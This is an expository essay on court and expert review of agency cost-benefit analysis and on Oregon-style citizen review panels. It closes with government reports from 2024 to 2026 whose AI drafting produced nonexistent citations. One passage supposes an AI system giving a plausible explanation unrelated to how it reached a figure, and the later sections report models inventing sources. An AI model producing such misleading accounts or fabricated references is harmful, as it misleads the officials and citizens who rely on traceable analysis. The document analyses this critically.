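Cecot and Viscusi reviewed 38 appeals court decisions that discussed an agency's cost-benefit analysis. They found the decisions by searching a legal database, then excluded those from before *State Farm*, those that higher courts had overturned, and those that dealt only with whether the law allowed such an analysis. More than half of the cases involved EPA or the Transportation Department. The courts accepted the analysis completely in almost 60% of the cases and criticized at least part of it in about 40%.

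Judges objected much more readily to a missing cost or alternative than to a questionable assumption. Cecot and Viscusi found only one case in which a court struck down a rule after considering only a challenge to the analysis's assumptions. In a 1985 case about car bumpers, the court found a "blatant" error but upheld the rule because the analysis as a whole was reasonable. But that year the same court rejected the Energy Department's 10% discount rate because the department had not adequately explained it. The judges did not consider the White House's recommendation of that rate a sufficient explanation.

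Courts have also faulted agencies for leaving out benefits. When NHTSA set fuel economy standards, it gave no dollar value to lower greenhouse gas emissions because estimates of that value varied so much. In 2008 an appeals court rejected that reasoning, saying the value was "certainly not zero".

Cecot and Viscusi saw no sign that the judges had misunderstood the economics. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since they relied on the judges' own accounts and had no independent answer to check them against. One of their examples is a 2012 decision against graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The Food and Drug Administration had estimated that the warnings would reduce the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the court used this against the agency. Cecot and Viscusi think the court read the statistics correctly, while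 other scholars think the agency had enough evidence. The article discloses that Viscusi had served as an expert for the tobacco industry in the matter.

The 38 cases are also a poor guide to the quality of agency analysis in general. Courts review only the rules that somebody with money and a legal injury chose to challenge. A bad analysis that supports a rule every large company likes may never reach a judge.

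### Whether the prospect of review improves analysis

Agencies know they may have to defend their analyses in court, so judicial review could improve even those that nobody challenges. Bull and Ellig tested this in two steps. First, they read 33 appeals court opinions to see whether judges examined an analysis more closely when Congress had given the agency more specific instructions. Judges nearly always examined the analysis closely when the law listed particular economic effects or told the agency which option to choose. When the law only told the agency to "consider" costs or be "reasonable", some judges looked closely and others deferred almost completely.

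Three fuel economy cases show how unpredictable the results of vague instructions can be. Each case concerned whether stricter standards would make cars smaller and more dangerous. The same appeals court accepted NHTSA's answer in 1990, called a similar answer "statistical legerdemain" in 1992, and accepted a revised version in 1995. The agency's work may have been worse in the second case, but Bull and Ellig think the judges were also stricter.

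For the second step, they used scores for 130 major regulations that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Evaluators at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, had graded the quality of each analysis and how much the agency claimed to have used it. Agencies tended to score higher when the law gave specific instructions about economic factors. Some parts of the analysis, including the treatment of benefits and costs, were also better when an appeals court had previously reviewed the agency's analysis of a similar rule.

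These results fit the theory that agencies work harder on an analysis when they expect judges to read it. But they are correlations, and they have other possible explanations. Congress may give detailed instructions mainly on subjects where good data exist, and an agency that has regulated the same thing for decades should get better at it with or without a lawsuit. The finding about specific laws also relies on only seven of the 33 opinions, one of which was fairly deferential. I trust the general direction of the results more than the size of any effect.

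### What challengers have to work with

A challenger can object to a model only if the agency has disclosed enough about it. Cecot and Hahn, in *Transparency in Agency Cost–Benefit Analysis*, measured disclosure in 50 analyses of significant rules from October 2015 to September 2018. Two reviewers checked each analysis against a list of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether it linked to the models it used.

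| Share of analyses | Executive agencies (37) | Independent agencies (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared no later than the proposed rule | 84% | 100% |
| Summary mentioned how the analysis related to the decision | 46% | 0% |
| Discussed any models | 75% | 31% |
| Described every named model in detail, if it named any | 70% | 25% |
| Linked to at least one named model, if it named any | 46% | 0% |
| Gave a source every time it discussed data | 11% | 8% |

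Almost none of the analyses linked to every model they named. For executive agencies, the article reports the share that did as 5% in its table but zero in its text. None of the analyses identified any model as especially important, so a reader with 60 days to comment might have trouble deciding which model to examine first.

The sampled analyses are also more complete than average, because for executive agencies Cecot and Hahn included only those that put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits. Only 22% of the 167 significant rules in the period had such an analysis. Cecot and Hahn's checklist records whether an analysis includes an item but doesn't assess whether the item is correct, so an agency could score well by describing a bad model in detail.

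The best-scoring analysis, for an Energy Department rule on commercial furnaces, shows that much more disclosure is possible. The department posted the analysis and all its models and spreadsheets two weeks before the proposed rule. Such disclosure is useful because it lets outsiders find errors. Outside economists examined one of the models behind the 2018 proposal to relax fuel economy standards and found errors serious enough to affect whether benefits exceeded costs. Yet when EPA staff had asked their partners at NHTSA for the source code, they received a compiled program whose calculations they could not fully inspect, according to press reports that Cecot and Hahn cite.

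### How closely judges should look

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Gersen and Vermeule argue that many lawyers expect far too much of agencies. An agency has limited time, money and information, so it may have good reasons not to study every alternative or look for the best one. If another year of research would delay a useful rule and probably change nothing, the agency can rationally stop researching. They would have courts require only that an agency act for reasons, which can include reasons for limiting its analysis.

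They also worry about explaining expert judgment to generalists. Some of what specialists know is hard to put into words, so an agency may lose in court even when its judgment is sound. Nguyen has a similar worry about transparency.

Gersen and Vermeule argue that the Supreme Court already takes their approach. From its 1982 term onward, the Court decided 64 claims that an agency had acted arbitrarily, and the agency lost only five. They think *Baltimore Gas* (1983) represents the law better than *State Farm* does. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court let nuclear regulators assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, and said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

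This conflicts less with Cecot and Viscusi's 40% than it seems to. Their figure includes any criticism of an analysis by an appeals court, while Gersen and Vermeule count agencies' defeats in the Supreme Court on all kinds of subjects. The justices choose their cases, often to correct lower courts, and Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge that agencies do worse in the appeals court that hears many regulatory cases.

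Masur and Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, defend close judicial review, including in the much-criticized decisions *Corrosion Proof Fittings* and *Business Roundtable*. They accept that agencies have more expertise than judges, but think agencies are also more likely to be biased, since their leaders answer to a president and usually come from one party. They argue that judges should review an agency's analysis more closely the more its bias matters relative to its expertise.

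Masur and Posner respond to the worry about generalist judges by arguing that numbers make expert work easier to check. A drug company's chief executive may know little about a new drug but can still ask its developers to estimate sales, costs and legal risks, and reject the proposal if the estimates don't support it. A judge can likewise check whether an agency counted the same effect twice or used different assumptions for benefits and costs. Masur and Posner agree that judges should be cautious when an estimate depends on expert judgment, such as how to reconcile conflicting studies.

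I find this persuasive for errors of consistency, which are fairly common and can be identified from the agency's own documents, but less so for errors in the inputs. In the filter example, a judge can see that the agency ignored the invoices but cannot easily tell whether the right price is $1 million or $2 million. Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, takes a sensible middle position. He would let agencies decline to quantify for good reasons, such as missing data or concerns about fairness and dignity, but would require them to give those reasons.

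Close review can also do harm by blocking a useful rule. After *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, EPA took until 2024 to ban the one type of asbestos still in use. It is hard to say how many illnesses the delay caused, but a ban may be justified even if the agency's analysis of it is defective. Courts can reduce this harm by leaving a rule in force while the agency repairs its analysis, as a lower court did after *Michigan*.

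### The law since 2024

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what words like "appropriate" or "feasible" require, including whether an agency may or must weigh costs. But the Court said judges should still defer to agencies on findings of fact and choices of policy. The decision therefore affects whether an agency needs an analysis much more than whether a court will accept its numbers.

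In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the duty to answer comments more strictly. EPA had written a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts from 23 states into others, and chose its requirements partly by comparing their cost with the pollution they would prevent. Courts then blocked the plan in about half of the states. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put the plan on hold in the rest, because EPA had probably failed to explain why the same requirements made sense with fewer states. The dissenters replied that the number of states did not seem to affect EPA's calculation.

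The case supports both sides of the argument about generalist judges. The question was fair, and EPA could have answered it more clearly. But the nine justices could not agree on how the calculation worked, and the majority opinion, as first released, repeatedly confused nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas.

In *Seven County* (2025), the Court moved toward deference again. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court wanted the review to cover more about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed, without dissent, and told judges to defer to agencies on how broad and detailed such reviews should be. Environmental reviews are not cost-benefit analyses, but agencies will surely cite the decision when challengers argue that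 an analysis leaves something out.

Agencies have begun to leave more dollar values out of their analyses. In 2025 the administration told them to stop putting a dollar value on damage from greenhouse gases unless a law plainly required it. In January 2026, EPA issued limits for new gas turbines without giving a dollar value for the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which it said were too uncertain. Also in 2025, the administration restored older White House guidance that uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, replacing a 2023 version that used 2%. A $150 million benefit in 30 years is worth about $83 million today at 2%, $62 million at 3% and $20 million at 7%.

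Challengers to such rules can cite the 2008 fuel economy decision and argue that an uncertain benefit is not zero, especially if the agency still gives costs in dollars. Agencies can reply with *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County*. The result will probably depend on the law and on how well the agency explains the change. If the agency still reports how many tons of pollution a rule would prevent, outsiders can partly undo the omission by multiplying the tons by the value per ton in its earlier analyses.

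### A model that nobody can explain

Suppose an agency uses an AI model to predict that the filter rule will prevent 40 deaths a year, and nobody, including the developers, can explain why the answer is 40 instead of 20. Such a case may soon arise, given that the Transportation Department uses Google's Gemini.

If the agency or its contractor could describe the model but refuses to, challengers can cite *Owner-Operator* as a fairly direct precedent. They would still need to say what they would have objected to and why the objection might matter, as courts have required in other cases.

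The outcome in court is harder to predict if the agency publishes everything it has, including the model, the data, its exact instructions to the model, and the results of tests on past rules. Commenters could then run the model themselves and look for strange behavior, such as a prediction that changes from 40 to 15 when someone rewords the question. The agency would have met much of its duty to disclose, but it still could not explain the most important number in its analysis.

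Judges have usually been lenient about the choice of model. Cecot and Viscusi quote a decision under which a court would reject a model only if it "bears no rational relationship" to the data. An agency could argue that a good record of predictions is a rational basis for using a model, just as doctors may prescribe an effective drug before anyone knows how it works. Gersen and Vermeule's approach would probably allow this if the agency had no better method available in time. But the argument requires predictions that can be checked against outcomes. Forecasts of next month's electricity demand can be checked this way, but estimates of deaths prevented can't, because no one can observe how many people would have died without the policy.

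Courts have considered secret scoring systems. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a company's secret formula when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had violated their rights by using performance scores they could not check. In both cases, the company that produced the scores knew how its formula worked, and the legal questions were about fairness to a particular person, so the decisions are only loosely relevant to a challenge to a regulation.

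An AI system could also write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached the number. Judges would usually accept the explanation in the record, because they rarely investigate an agency's real motives, but they can do so when there is strong evidence that the stated reason is false. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason seemed contrived. Commenters would have a similar argument if they could show that the system gave the same number whatever the explanation said.

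I suspect a court would accept an unexplained model as one of several pieces of evidence, particularly if simpler methods gave similar answers. A court would be much more likely to strike down a rule that depended entirely on the figure of 40 deaths, especially if a commenter had given a specific reason to doubt it and the agency could reply only that the model had produced it.

### Reviewers who do not wait for a lawsuit

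Some governments also have permanent offices where professional reviewers check analyses before a rule takes effect. These offices can examine rules that nobody would challenge in court.

| Reviewer | What it reviews | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), United States | Significant rules, before publication | Return a rule to the agency |
| Regulatory Policy Committee, United Kingdom | Departments' impact assessments | Publish an opinion that an assessment is not fit for purpose |
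| Regulatory Scrutiny Board, European Union | The European Commission's impact assessments | Give a negative opinion, which normally sends the assessment back for revision |

OIRA has the most power to stop a rule, but it is part of the White House, so it is a weak check on an analysis that the president wants. For decades it also did not review independent agencies such as the SEC, until a 2025 executive order extended its review to them. Cecot and Viscusi think courts can catch errors that OIRA overlooks or tolerates for political reasons.

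The British committee, set up in 2009, consists of outside experts. It judges the evidence and leaves the policy to ministers, who can go ahead despite a bad rating. The European board includes Commission officials and outsiders. The Commission can overrule it after a second negative opinion, but the opinions become public with the proposal, so members of the European Parliament can read the board's objections.

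None of these reviewers lets an affected company or citizen demand an answer, and a government can sometimes avoid them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening corporate sustainability reporting rules without preparing a full impact assessment. The European Ombudsman later found maladministration in how the Commission handled the proposal.

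## Citizen panels as judges of expert claims

Judges and regulatory reviewers assess policy analysis as part of their jobs. Some governments have also asked ordinary citizens to assess it. These governments usually choose a few dozen people at random, give them several days with experts, and publish the panel's conclusions.

These citizens can judge a claim on its merits or judge which source to believe. For the invented tax, anyone with a calculator can check the multiplication. But if two economists disagree about how far sales will fall, a citizen who cannot follow their statistics has to decide which economist deserves more trust.

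### Deciding whom to believe

Voters have far less information than a panel gets, and they often rely on sources they trust. *When Good Voters Make Bad Policies*, by Gastil, Reedy and Wells, describes a study of five insurance measures on a California ballot. People who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like better-informed people. But other research cited in the paper found that endorsements can mislead even voters who are thinking fairly carefully.

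The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a more thorough approach in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who hears two experts disagree can consider:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- whether other experts agree
- how people who assess expertise, such as the universities that award degrees, rate each of them
- whether either expert has an interest in the answer
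- how often each has been right before

Goldman saw problems with most of these. A novice may notice that one expert left an objection unanswered, but that expert may just be a poor debater. Agreement from other experts adds nothing if they would have repeated the first expert's view whether or not it was true. He thought an expert's past record might be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But a novice can rarely check a budget score this way.

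Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that people with an ordinary education and internet access can judge scientific testimony reasonably well. They should look at experts' training and standing in the relevant field, their honesty (including conflicts of interest), and whether they act responsibly, for example by submitting work to peer review and dropping claims that others have refuted. They should then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson thinks people can reach a clear answer about climate change this way. They often can't for a tax estimate, because qualified and honest economists disagree about how people respond to taxes.

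The criteria can also favor the wrong person. Herndon was a graduate student when he challenged the debt paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, Harvard professors with a celebrated book on financial crises. A novice who went by credentials and past record would have sided with the professors. But Herndon was right about the spreadsheet, and someone with no training in economics could have confirmed it by counting the rows in the formula. A panel should therefore probably check what it can for itself before deciding whom to trust.

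### How the Oregon panels work

The best-studied example is Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR). Oregonians can put a proposed law, called an initiative or ballot measure, to a statewide vote, and the state mails every registered voter a pamphlet about the measures. The legislature authorized a trial of the CIR for 2010 and made it permanent in 2011. Gastil and Knobloch, in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, describe the original five-day process:

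1. Healthy Democracy Oregon, a nonprofit, invited 10,000 randomly chosen voters. About 3.5% replied. For each panel, it picked 24 of them to match the electorate's age, gender, ethnicity, education, party and place of residence, and paid them $150 a day plus expenses.
2. On Monday, panelists practiced picking out claims and writing questions.
3. On Tuesday, advocates for and against the measure presented their cases and rebutted each other.
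4. On Wednesday, panelists questioned witnesses they had chosen from a list.
5. On Thursday, the advocates made closing arguments and the panelists began drafting.
6. On Friday, they finished a page for the pamphlet. It contained "key findings" that at least 14 panelists supported, followed by arguments for and against from the panelists on each side.

Panelists mostly voted by keypad, so that others could not see their choices and pressure them. Later panels usually had about 20 members and lasted around four days. The share of panelists who felt they had definitely learned enough to decide fell from 90% in 2010 to 68% in 2016. The shorter schedule may explain this, but the later measures may also have been more complicated.

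People who will give up a week to discuss a ballot measure may differ from their neighbors in ways that matching by age and party does not correct. The panels are also too small to serve as opinion polls, so the reasons they give are more useful than their vote counts. Even with a random sample of 24, the standard error on an evenly divided question is √(0.25 / 24), or about 10 percentage points. The panel's 13–11 vote for a 2010 medical marijuana measure therefore gave almost no indication of how the state would vote, and the measure lost.

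### Two claims on the way to print

The first panel considered Measure 73, which proposed a 25-year minimum sentence for repeat offenders in certain sex crimes and at least 90 days in jail for a third drunk-driving conviction. The measure's lead advocate told panelists that they could not learn enough about sentencing without extensive training, which some of them found disrespectful. Most said they had started the week undecided, and by the end only 3 of the 24 supported the measure.

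The supporters' advocates had claimed, without giving evidence, that every $1 spent on incarceration saves the state $4. Panelists later saw a chart that put the saving at $1.03. On Friday, the three panelists in favor discussed whether to use the $4 figure. According to the transcript, one said they had no way of showing it was true, another recalled the $1.03, and they left the claim out.

This decision was sensible, because the panelists didn't need to know how to estimate the benefits of prison to see that the claim had no source and that another figure contradicted it. But they also left out the $1.03 figure, so voters did not learn that the measure might barely pay for itself. The Citizens' Initiative Review statement for Measure 73 includes the supporters' vaguer claim that "statistics support" the effectiveness of mandatory sentencing in reducing violent crime. On the same page, 21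 of the 24 panelists agreed that mandatory minimum sentences had not proven a significant deterrent to drunk driving or sex crimes. Both claims could be true, since they are about different crimes, but a voter would have trouble telling whether they are.

In 2016, a similar panel in Arizona considered marijuana legalization, and a claim about tax revenue did reach print. The Yes campaign said that a new tax would raise over $80 million a year. *Assessment of the 2016 Arizona Citizens' Initiative Review Pilot on Proposition 205* (Gastil, Reedy and colleagues, 2016) traces this claim to an analysis by the legislature's budget staff. The panel accepted the claim and wrote that the measure "would" generate the money. After the panel had finished, the Morrison Institute, the university center that sponsored the review, changed "would" to "could" because it worried that the stronger wording might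 count as campaigning.

"Could" is arguably the better word for a forecast, but the panelists had not chosen it. The version of the statement with "would" includes an assurance that nobody altered it, which the version with "could" lacks. Organizers who think a panel has overstated something should ask the panelists to reconsider or add a signed note, so that readers know whose judgment they are reading.

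### How accurate the statements are

The evaluators checked the panels' claims after most of the early reviews. In 2010, a research assistant compared each claim with the transcripts and the documents panelists had seen, and the initial analysis found no inaccuracies or exaggerations. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues report in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* that testimony, documents or the measures supported all the key findings from the two 2012 panels. Their main complaint was a confusing sentence about casinos. The Arizona evaluation also found no clear factual errors and described the statements from 2010 to 2014 as highly accurate.

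This is good evidence that panelists rarely invent or garble facts. It is weaker evidence that their numbers are right, because a claim can match the testimony and still be wrong. For example, the 21 opponents of Measure 73 wrote that it would require spending $238 million over ten years. The official projection was $1.4 million in the first year, rising to between $18 million and $29 million a year after five years. If costs rose steadily and then stayed level, the ten-year total would be roughly $140 million to $220 million. The opponents may have used another estimate, but they did not name it in their statement.

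Some of the findings that citizen panels report are opinions. In 2014, a panel reviewing the labeling of genetically modified food listed as a key finding that if stores are going to sell modified salmon, "we should label them". A fact-checker cannot confirm or refute an opinion like this, and listing it beside facts is misleading.

The rules can also keep out true and useful information. The Measure 73 panel wanted to tell voters that the measure improperly combined two unrelated issues, sex crimes and drunk driving. Panelists saved this point for a section called "shared agreement" and learned too late that the law allowed only neutral statements there, so the point appeared nowhere on the page.

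The evaluators were not entirely independent. Gastil helped originate the idea of the CIR in a 2000 book. In 2010, the research team reviewed the draft arguments and pointed out errors before publication, so it later assessed text it had helped correct. Panelists from the opposing side and the organizers' staff took part in this checking, which caught at least one large numerical mistake. The checking probably improved the statements, but it also means that the accuracy of the final page doesn't measure only what 24 citizens can do. A reader applying Goldman's fourth criterion, interests, would want someone with no connection to the CIR to repeat the checks.

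### What readers learn

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of how the panels affect voters. It combines survey experiments on 13 reviews held from 2010 to 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement, official information, both or neither. They then asked the voters whether a series of claims about the ballot measure were true or false.

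Each answer received a score from −2, for a confident wrong answer, to +2, for a confident right one. In total, 10,872 voters produced 67,120 scores on 82 claims.

Overall, 44% of answers were correct among people who had not seen the statement. The study gives a figure of "about 60%" for readers, but it also reports a gain of about 10 points, or 23%, which implies 54%. The lower figure is probably right, as it fits the reported odds ratio of 1.45 much better. That ratio means the odds of a more accurate score were 45% higher for readers.

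The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.24. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average reader did better than about 57% of non-readers. The gain is small but useful for a single page. The statement also did somewhat better than the state's own guide:

| Comparison | Correct without the panel's statement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
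| Official guide alone, or panel's statement alone | 44% | 50% |
| Official guide alone, or both together | 49% | 60% |

(The percentages for the official guide differ because the two comparisons cover different sets of measures.)

The study also tested for motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept facts that suit one's side and reject the rest. If people had reasoned this way, the party whose members already knew more should have gained more from the statement, while the other side ignored it. Democrats were slightly more accurate than Republicans at the start, but the statement helped both about equally. Democrats started out significantly ahead on three of the 18 food labeling claims that the study examined more closely. Republicans gained more on one of these three, but the difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

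These results are encouraging, but most of the measures were not major partisan battles, and the initial gap between the parties was tiny. The same approach might fail on immigration or abortion. When researchers asked Arizona voters whether they would still believe the panel if another source refuted it, supporters of legalization were inclined to say yes, while other voters were more hesitant. The panel's page mostly favored legalization, so voters may have been more willing to keep believing a source that agreed with them.

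Reading the statement significantly improved accuracy on 33 of the 69 claims with enough respondents to test, and significantly reduced it on three. After the correction for multiple tests, 21 of the improvements remained significant and none of the reductions did. The evidence of harm is weak, because chance would produce one or two significant reductions among 69 tests even if the statements had no effect. But accuracy on those three claims fell by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, which is large enough that organizers should test a draft on ordinary readers before they print it.

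The result for Measure 73 is more troubling. In a 2010 experiment, roughly two-thirds of decided voters in the comparison groups planned to support the measure, compared with only about 40% of those who read the panel's statement. In the pooled study, the Measure 73 review was the only one of 13 that did not improve factual accuracy, although Gastil and Knobloch had originally reported gains in knowledge. The panel seems to have changed many minds without improving factual accuracy, perhaps because readers found the arguments persuasive, which is legitimate, or because they simply followed the 21–3 vote. The second explanation is less likely, because most people who had read the statement could not say how the panel voted.

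In any case, the measure passed with 57% of the vote. Many voters had never heard of the panel.

### Reasons for caution

Most participants in the pooled study came from an online panel run by Qualtrics, a survey company. They had signed up to take surveys and may read more carefully than other voters. Random assignment makes the comparison between readers and non-readers fair, but it does not make either group typical of the electorate.

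The researchers also showed people the page and tested them in the same survey, so the results do not measure how much anyone remembered when voting. In 2012, 44% of Oregon voters read the statement on a tax measure and 53% read the one on casinos. If half of all voters read a statement and each gained 10 points, the average gain across all voters would be about 5 points.

The true-or-false questions were also fairly simple, and there were about six per review on average. In Arizona, all four came from the panel's own page. Such a test is a good measure of whether readers absorbed what the panel wrote, but it gives little evidence of whether they could evaluate a new argument and none of whether the panel chose the most important facts.

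A panel's choice of facts depends heavily on its witnesses. In 2010, panelists chose witnesses from a list that the organizers had prepared with input from the advocates, so they could not easily call an expert whom neither group had thought of. Witnesses also learned only the evening before that the panel wanted them, and some could not come. The opponents of the 2010 marijuana measure had jobs more than two hours away and missed part of the week. Another measure was not chosen for review partly because it had no organized opposition, although voters might need an independent review most when nobody is funding the other side.

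The risk of bias would be lower if each campaign named some witnesses, a university or library added others, and the full list was published. Panelists should also be able to ask for an expert who is not on the list, even if that person can only answer by video.

The CIR has depended mainly on donations and grants, which has limited the number of reviews. In 2010, the organizers could afford only two panels and had to choose between measures. Oregon held two statewide reviews in each of the elections of 2010, 2012 and 2014, but only one in 2016. The published evaluations end with the 2018 reviews, so the program's status in 2025 and 2026 is unclear from them. Oregon made the CIR permanent in 2011, but this did not guarantee a panel at every election. The easiest way to find out whether a panel met is to look for its statement in the voters' pamphlet.

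### Panels and disputed models

None of these evaluations tested whether citizens can tell a good quantitative model from a bad one. A few panels have come close.

In 2014, a panel in Phoenix reviewed a proposal to change city pensions and found two estimates that seemed to contradict each other. In one, the proposal would cost taxpayers $350 million, and in the other it would save them up to $500 million. The panel printed both, with part of the explanation for the difference. The cost estimate came from a review in which the pension board's lawyers thought that all but one section of the proposal would probably face a legal challenge. The savings estimate came from a study of the entire proposal.

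A voter could use these figures to judge whether the proposal is likely to save money. Suppose the first figure applies if courts strike down the rest of the proposal and the second if all of it survives. If *p* is the chance that it all survives, the expected saving in millions of dollars is 500*p* − 350(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above about 41%. The panel did not estimate that chance or explain how the actuaries got their numbers, but it helped readers see that the disagreement was partly about the courts.

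The Oregon panel of 2016 had a harder problem because experts disagreed about who would ultimately pay for Measure 97, a tax on large corporations' sales that would have raised about $3 billion a year. In its key findings, the panel cited a law professor who thought shareholders and investors would probably bear 75% of the burden. The nine panelists opposed to the measure wrote that the estimate of its overall impact was based on consumers bearing 50%, and that nobody could determine the true share. If consumers bore 25% instead of 50%, they would pay about $750 million a year less.

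Here the panel mostly reported a disagreement between sources. It named the professor, so readers could look up her qualifications, but it gave her estimate more prominence than the competing assumption without explaining why. The panel would have helped readers more by printing the two assumptions side by side and saying what evidence each side had offered.

A 2016 citizens' jury in South Australia came closer to judging a model. The state government asked more than 300 people whether to pursue a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste. Consultants had projected a profit of more than 100 billion Australian dollars over the life of the project. Their estimate depended heavily on what other countries would pay, and there was no existing market price to use. Two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan under any circumstances, and the jury complained in its report that the forecasts relied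 on unsupported assumptions.

The jurors had identified a real weakness without running the model. But many also distrusted the government or worried about safety and the consent of Aboriginal communities, so the vote reflected not only their views on the economics. Uncertainty about the price also does not show that the profit estimate was too high.

Residents of Pickering, an English town that often floods, went further in a project that began in 2007. A small group spent about a year with university researchers and helped build a computer model to test whether small earth dams upstream would reduce flooding. They could suggest features of the river that the experts had missed and see how the results changed. The residents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and few governments could offer this much time with experts for every disputed estimate. Still, the project suggests that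 citizens can contribute more when they can change a model's assumptions than when they only hear rival experts describe it.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving several panels the same policy estimate with different errors planted in it, such as a formula that omits some households, a benefit counted twice, or an implausible response to a tax. Other panels would get a sound version, to measure how often citizens object to good work. The researchers would know the right answer, as they do in many experiments where people judge arguments by AI systems, so they could measure which errors the panels caught and whether better witnesses or more time helped. Citizens would probably do better on the double counting than on the tax response, for the same reason that generalist judges do.

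## Language models in government analysis and the tracing of sources

The Measure 73 panelists in Oregon left out a claim about prison savings partly because they had no source for it. Checking whether a claim has a source has become a less useful test since governments began drafting documents with language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting the likely next words. A language model can produce a citation for almost any claim, complete with authors, journal and page numbers, whether or not the source exists.

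An analysis is traceable if readers can follow each claim back to its source and to the person or system it came from. Traceability is different from accuracy. If the analyst in the tax example simply guessed that sales would fall by 5%, the guess might be right, but readers couldn't trace it. If another analyst took the 5% from a real study of cigarettes, readers could trace it, but it might still be badly wrong because the bill taxes soft drinks.

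A citation can also mislead readers about where a number came from. If an analyst settles on 5% and then asks a language model for a supporting study, the study may exist and agree with the figure, but an auditor who checks it would learn nothing about why the analyst chose 5%. Nguyen worried that experts would invent reasons to satisfy outsiders, which is very easy to do with a language model.

### Invented references, 2024 to 2026

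In one of the first cases, in 2024, Alaska's education commissioner used an AI system to help draft a policy on cellphones in schools. The draft that reached the state board of education cited studies that did not exist. The Alaska Beacon, a local news site, discovered this by looking for the studies.

The best-known case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which a commission led by U.S. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released in May 2025. Reporters from the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 cited sources did not appear to exist (*'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, Undark, 2025). They tried the links, searched for exact titles, checked the cited journal issues, and emailed the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes replied that she had not written the study of adolescent anxiety listed under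 her name. A search for the title of an asthma study returned only the commission's own report.

The White House press secretary called the problems "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether AI was involved. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that people often treat as a sign of ChatGPT. The marker is good circumstantial evidence of AI use, particularly alongside the fake studies, but it does not establish how much of the report a model wrote.

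The administration replaced all seven references by the next day. Two of the replacements were real studies by the same authors, and the other five were completely different. If a claim stays in a report while its source changes, the first source was probably never the basis for the claim. According to The BMJ, the corrections introduced new errors, and officials kept making changes but stopped recording them. They also removed the ChatGPT marker. A reader opening the report a month later would have had trouble finding out what the original cited.

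In the middle of 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the government's rules and computer system for penalizing unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in the report and alerted journalists. Fortune (2025) reports that the errors included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

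Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI tools to analyze the system's computer code. They also show that Deloitte used generative AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte later admitted that this had probably contributed to the errors. One invented book, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, appeared on five pages. She had written blog posts with similar titles, which may be why the reference looked plausible.

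The department complained that Deloitte had apologized for "poorly transcribed" citations without telling it that AI was the cause. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587, roughly 22% of the contract's value of about A$440,000. Deloitte replied that its findings and recommendations had not changed. It also added a note on AI to the report's methodology, but in its letter it described the note as covering the approved work on computer code, not the faulty work on citations. The public notice from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten the summary of the court case.

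The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two cases within three months. The first was its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and universities that took 18 months to produce and cost C$755,000. In September 2025, journalists found that it contained at least 15 citations to sources that did not exist. One was to a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. CBC, quoted by Price (2025) in *Canada*, traced the film to a made-up example in a university style guide that showed students how to format a citation.

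The education minister told reporters that AI had "absolutely not" produced the document, according to VOCM (2025), a local radio station. After an election brought in a new government, his former department attributed the false references to AI. The two professors who led the work said they could only assume that the errors had happened inside government. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the department hired an outside firm to check every reference. The check should show which sources exist, but it may never show who added the false ones, because the people involved apparently kept no record that would show this.

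The second document was a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for nearly C$1.6 million. In The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, the reporter Justin Brake identified at least four false citations, mainly by asking the people named in them. One was given as evidence for the claim that paying nurses to stay costs less than recruiting new ones. Martha MacLeod, named in it as a co-author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Another was attached to the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workloads.

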